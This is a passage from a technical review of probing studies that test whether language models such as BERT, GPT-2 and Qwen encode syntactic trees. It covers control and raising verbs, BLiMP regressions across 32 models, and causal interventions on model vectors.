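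| they–annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 | < 0.001 |
| they–to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 0.035 |
| they–him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 | < 0.001 |
| annoy–him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

All three distances into the lower clause are longer after control verbs, as predicted. The distance between "annoy" and "him", which should not change, stays the same. Linear distance is constant within each matched pair of sentences and varies only with the length of the object ("him" or "the king"). Kennedy included it in the statistical model for the word pairs that involve the object.

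The design also rules out a stronger baseline than the chain: static word vectors with position codes. "They" and "annoy" are the same words in the same positions in both sentences, so this baseline would give the same distance in each. The difference must come from context, and only the main verb differs. However, even an untrained network mixes each word's identity into the vectors around it. A probe on BERT with random weights would show whether that mixing alone can separate the two groups of verbs.

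Meaning is harder to rule out. The people who "wanted" are involved in two events, wanting and annoying, while those who "seemed" are involved only in annoying. A model could place "they" closer to "annoy" in the second case because of this difference, without representing any extra layer of structure. Kennedy accepts that the results may reflect these differences in meaning, but argues that syntax and semantics can't be fully separated.

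The results for "to" support the explanation that word meaning produces the effect. Like "annoy", "to" lies inside the extra layer, so its distance from "they" should also be longer after control verbs. Separate analyses of the eight models found a significant difference in only two, RoBERTa-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kennedy suggests that vectors may encode structure differently for words with so little meaning. But if the effect mostly disappears for such a word, the simplest explanation is that it depends on meaning.

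Replacing the lower verb with an invented word, as in "They wanted to povicate him", would remove any familiar connection between its meaning and that of the main verb. The main verb would have to be a real one, because an invented verb would be neither raising nor control. If a difference between raising and control sentences remained after the replacement, it would be better evidence for structure.

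### When one of the matched sentences is longer

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* applies the same idea to questions with three kinds of lower clause. In all three, the subject and verb of that clause are one UD edge apart, but their linear distance varies. The last column shows how much the predicted distance changes from the first question, as a range over 13 models.

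| Question | Pair | Linear distance | Change in predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | him–eat | 1 | |
| What did she expect him to eat? | him–eat | 2 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| What did she think he ate? | he–ate | 1 | −0.10 to −0.29 |

The paper explains the opposite signs with phases, a concept from Chomsky's minimalist programme. In this theory, grammar builds a sentence in stages, called phases, and closes off each one when it is complete. "He ate" forms a phase that contains both words, whereas a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat" in "him to eat". The theory makes no predictions about vectors, so the paper also assumes that words in the same completed phase have closer vectors.

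Linear distance predicts the increase for "him to eat", because "to" comes between the two words. Only the decrease for "he ate" needs another explanation, which could be the word forms. "He" is a subject form and "ate" is a tensed verb, so they fit together in a way that "him" and "eat" don't. The paper is right that linear distance alone can't produce both signs, but distance and word forms together could. Since the compared words differ, even static vectors with position codes might show the pattern.

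A control experiment used "expect" as the main verb in both questions, comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The distance was larger for "him to eat" in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. The main verb's meaning can't be the cause, but linear distance predicts the same order. Linear distance can't explain the decrease for "he ate" relative to the first question, but that decrease was less reliable here, with a positive median change in four of the 13 models.

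A third experiment does hold the word positions constant. The researchers ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" but replaced its internal vector for "expect" with the vector for a verb like "think" from a matching question. The text stays the same, so neither linear distance nor the forms of "him" and "eat" can explain a change. If the models track phases, "him" and "eat" should move closer together while "what" and "him" move apart. The reverse replacement should have the opposite effects.

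All four changes went in the predicted direction in eight of the 13 models. If the signs were random and the reverse replacement always mirrored the first, this would happen in only about three models. Swapping in another verb of the same class had smaller effects with no consistent direction. The researchers have no general explanation for why the other five models didn't fit the prediction. They suspect that in one of these, Qwen3-4B, the original result depends more on surface features or length than on phases.

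This is the best evidence in the paper for structure beyond the UD tree, and it doesn't depend on the chain. But it can't distinguish the effect of phases from the effect of what a model has learned about verbs. "Think" is usually followed by a full clause with its own subject, so its vector may lead later layers to represent "him" more like the subject of "eat". That would be grammatical information, but it would not require anything as specific as a phase.

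### Control verbs and the nearest noun

Control verbs can also make the nearest noun the wrong answer. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. The nearest noun before "leave" is right for "told", an object-control verb, and wrong for "promised", a subject-control verb, even though the words occupy the same positions in both sentences. Enhanced UD adds an edge to record who leaves, but basic UD trees don't, so an ordinary UUAS gives no credit for getting this right.

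Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half with object control and half with subject control. They asked models who the understood subject was, and separately trained a linear classifier to choose between the two nouns from the models' vectors. Unlike a distance probe, this classifier produces no tree, so the equivalent of the linear tree is the rule "choose the nearest noun". That rule scores 100% on object control and 0% on subject control. Its average of 50% looks like guessing, so the two types need separate scores.

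| Model and task | Type | Model's answers correct (%) | Classifier correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base, question | object | 37.5 | 91.7 |
| | subject | 70.8 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, question | object | 58.3 | 84.7 |
| | subject | 25.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct, question | object | 83.3 | 100 |
| | subject | 79.2 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct, paraphrase | object | 95.8 | 100 |
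| | subject | 58.3 | 100 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that models represent the right noun but fall back on the nearest one when they answer. The two Instruct models fit this description in some tasks, but the base model does the opposite and answers subject-control questions better. The result for the largest model also depends on the format. Averaged over both orders of the answer options, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 89.6% on object-control items and 93.8% on subject-control items. There were only 24 items of each type, so one item changes the score by about four percentage points.

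The classifier scores well on both types, so it can't be relying on the nearest noun. It could be relying on the main verb, since a classifier that detects "promised" can choose "John" without any representation of who leaves. All eight German subject-control items use the same verb, "versprach", which makes this shortcut easy. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier with all the sentences for one verb left out, tested it on those sentences, and repeated this for every verb.

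Qwen3-14B passed on subject control. The accuracy of the classifier that used the vectors of the second noun and the lower verb fell only from 95.8% to 94.4%, even though it had to classify the German sentences without having seen "versprach" in training. In the six smaller models of the main comparison, accuracy dropped by 30 points or more, so their high scores came largely from recognising verbs. Every model passed on object control, but this is weak evidence because the 24 items use about 23 different verbs, so leaving out a verb usually removes just one sentence, as the ordinary test does.

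## Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour across models

If a probe score measures syntax that language models use, models with higher scores should also follow grammatical rules more reliably. Researchers can check this by running a probe and a grammar test on many models and comparing the results. The check works only if the grammar test depends on syntax and the models differ enough on both measures.

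### A test made of sentence pairs

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, a widely used test of English grammar for language models. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, all generated from templates. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual English speakers agreed with the answer key 88.6% of the time, and GPT-2, the best model in the original comparison, scored 81.5%.

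The sets cover 12 areas of grammar (13 by the count in later work). Besides subject–verb agreement, these areas include anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves", not "herself"), irregular forms ("Aaron broke the unicycle", not "broken") and filler–gap dependencies, where a word like "who" belongs to a verb later in the sentence.

### Regressions on 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, 21 of which process text from left to right, like GPT-2 and Llama. They trained three linear probes on each model, using Penn Treebank sentences with UD trees from an automatic parser. The probes were the structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal version of it, and the head word probe. The head word probe picks a head for each word, so its score depends on the direction of each dependency.

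To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its vector at the probed layer. They picked a layer for each model by its score on the Penn Treebank and then ran the probes on the grammatical BLiMP sentences. For each probe they fitted the line

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × attachment score

with one data point per model.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
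|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Based on the first slope, a model whose UUAS is 10 points higher would score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the three slopes is statistically significant, and the attachment scores explain at most 5% of the variation in accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues also fitted the line separately for each of the 13 areas, correcting for the number of tests. Subject–verb agreement and filler–gap dependencies seem to require a parse, but probe scores did not predict accuracy on either. The relation was significant only for anaphor agreement, with p = 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal one. These two results are not independent, because the probes rank the models in nearly the same order. The head word probe showed no relation for anaphor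 agreement.

### A control probe for the quality of the vectors

Even a strong relation would not have proved that models use the trees. Some models may have better vectors, which would make any probe more accurate and also improve the model's grammar. Agarwal and colleagues designed a control probe to measure the general quality of a model's vectors. Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can memorise.

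The control probe is also a linear map, but it learns to predict the distance between two words' GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method for making static word vectors, which largely reflect word meaning. Both words in a pair always have the same part-of-speech tag, such as singular noun, so distinguishing nouns from verbs doesn't help the probe. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual GloVe distances.

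Agarwal and colleagues then added the control score to the regression as a second predictor. If general quality had produced the relation for anaphor agreement, the structural probe's slope should have shrunk. It hardly changed, from 0.165 to 0.168, and remained significant. By itself, the control score did not predict anaphor agreement.

They doubt the relation because of a result on irregular forms, where the control score explained 30% of the variation in accuracy. That is about as much as the structural probe explained for anaphor agreement (27%). They argue that if a probe without syntax can predict accuracy on one grammatical test, a syntactic probe's fit to a single test is not good evidence either.

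This is a fair warning, but choosing "broke" over "broken" depends largely on knowing verb forms. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words gets 79.5% of these pairs right, its best result in any area. A probe for word meaning could therefore really be related to irregular forms, and that would not make the anaphor result a coincidence. A better reason for caution, which Agarwal and colleagues also mention, is that the models all score close to the maximum on anaphor agreement, above about 93%, so the slope describes very small differences.

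### The edge that decides the pair

UUAS averages over many edges that are irrelevant to the grammatical choice. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", "donate" has to agree with "guests", five words earlier. The linear tree contains three of the six gold edges, but it joins "donate" to "waiter". A probe that missed only the edge between "guests" and "donate" would still score 83%.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested these critical edges in four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on subject–verb agreement and two on filler–gap dependencies. For each pair, they recorded whether the probe found the critical edge and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed in only 40–60% of pairs for most models.

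This agreement figure also needs a baseline. If a probe finds the edge in 60% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 60% of pairs, the two would agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases even if they were unrelated. If both figures were 90%, they would agree in 82% of cases by chance. Agreement of 40–60% on difficult sets is therefore roughly what we would expect without any connection, and high agreement on an easy set would be little evidence of one.

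They also compared each model's UUAS on the pairs it got right with its UUAS on the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right.

There is good reason to expect a weak connection for the left-to-right models. These models compute the probability of "donate" from the words before it, but the probe needs the vector for "donate", which the model computes only after processing the word. By then the verb's plural form can help identify the subject. The critical edge therefore measures what the model encodes after processing the correct verb, whereas the BLiMP choice depends mostly on its predictions before the verb.

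### Why the relation might be missing

The regressions do not rule out a relation. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.57 for 32 models. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several models belong to the same family and are not independent. The scores also cover a narrow range, roughly 65 to 80 for UUAS and 78% to 86% for BLiMP, which makes a relation harder to detect.

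Adjacency could make this problem worse. About half of the edges in English text join neighbouring words, so a 20-point difference between two models on longer edges becomes only about 10 points of UUAS. Halving every difference would not by itself weaken a correlation, but models may also differ on neighbouring edges in ways unrelated to BLiMP. If they varied equally and independently on both kinds of edge, and only accuracy on the longer ones was related to BLiMP, a true correlation of 0.5 would fall to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. A study with 32 models can only just detect a correlation of that size.

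This is an inference, since Agarwal and colleagues did not split their scores by edge length. They could test it by repeating the regressions without edges between neighbours. It would not explain the results for the critical edges in the agreement sentences, because those edges span several positions.

BLiMP is also an imperfect measure of syntax. The model that counts five-word sequences gets 61.2% overall, so local word patterns are enough for some pairs. Sentence probability also depends on meaning and word frequency. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to distinguish normal sentences from ones with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The classifier was more accurate than the models' own probabilities on BLiMP, but less accurate on pairs that differ only in plausibility. Probability-based BLiMP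 accuracy may therefore understate the grammatical information in a model's vectors.

Still, BLiMP measures something consistent. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports that models rank similarly across the areas of grammar BLiMP tests, and that larger models and those trained on more data generally score higher. UUAS does not follow this pattern, since GPT-J scores lower than the much smaller BERT-base.

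Other measures taken from vectors do improve with model size. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), Li and Kim tested a simple linear classifier for grammaticality on 25 models. It worked on 13% of the BLiMP sets for a model with 14 million parameters and on 94% for one with 14 billion. The classifier produces no tree, so its success does not show that larger models parse better. But it suggests that the missing relation comes from what attachment scores measure rather than from a general failure of linear probes.

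Models could also be encoding the trees without using them. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative result "preempts" this question, but a comparison across models cannot settle it, because every model might use its trees and the differences on BLiMP might come from vocabulary. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* takes the more cautious view that probes and behavioural tests capture different aspects of syntactic knowledge.

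### Changing the vectors and observing the output

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by changing the vectors and running the rest of the model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that a successful probe shows that the information is present, and that if performance drops when researchers remove the information, the model was using it.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) intervened on BERT-large as it filled the gap in ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. They trained distance probes, then adjusted the sentence's vectors in small steps to bring the predicted distances closer to those of one parse.

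Pushing the vectors towards the plural parse made plural verbs more likely, especially in the middle layers. Adjacency can't explain the difference, because both parses have the same words in the same positions and therefore the same linear tree. Nonlinear distance probes had larger effects than the linear one, and depth probes had no consistent effect. The interventions had little effect in a BERT model trained further to answer questions, even though probes scored well on its vectors.

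A model can seem to encode syntax without using it if it stores syntactic information redundantly, as Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found in BERT (*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*). Half of a vector contained almost as much information about a word's depth in the tree as the whole vector did. A probe may therefore learn to read one copy while the model uses another, and changing the probe's copy would then not affect the model's behaviour.

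They randomly set some of the probes' inputs to zero during training so that the probes would use all the copies. Interventions with these probes did change the question-answering model's answers. Pushing the model's vectors towards the correct parse also improved its answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?" The new probes were worse at parsing, but interventions with them had larger effects on the model, so a higher probe score does not mean that a probe is closer to what the model uses.

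They found no such effect in two BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. No intervention on the ambiguous test sentences shifted the predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. They measured the vectors of one of these models, which contained as much information about depth as those of the question-answering model. This is better evidence that a model can encode depth without using it, although the probes could still have missed another copy of the information.

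The evidence that left-to-right models use tree distances is weaker. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, changed GPT-2's vectors partway through sentences such as "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" can be what the band left or the subject of the next clause, as in "the party went on". They compared three probes that predict a parser's next step before the model reads the next word, which avoids the timing problem with critical edges.

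Only one probe, which used a small neural network and a stack (a list of the phrases built so far), changed GPT-2's predictions as intended. At best, it made the matching continuation about eight times as likely. The probe based on Hewitt and Manning's distances did not have the expected effect. Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) objects that their method assumes a parsing mechanism GPT-2 is unlikely to have.

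Redundancy may also explain a recent result for attention heads. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences like "The woman by the window is", they forced all four to attend only to "window". They then measured whether the model preferred a word that suits the woman ("amused") or the window ("dusty"), on a scale from 0 (it treats the window as the subject) to 1 (it treats the woman as the subject). The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 can evidently identify the subject without these heads.

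An intervention that works is better evidence that a model uses the parse than a correlation across models, because it changes one model while keeping the sentence fixed. But it may change more than the parse. For example, pushing BERT's vectors towards the plural parse could also add information about plurality directly. A useful control would push the vectors towards the linear tree by the same amount. That tree favours neither "was" nor "were", so if this raised the probability of plural verbs as much, the original effect would not be specific to the parse.
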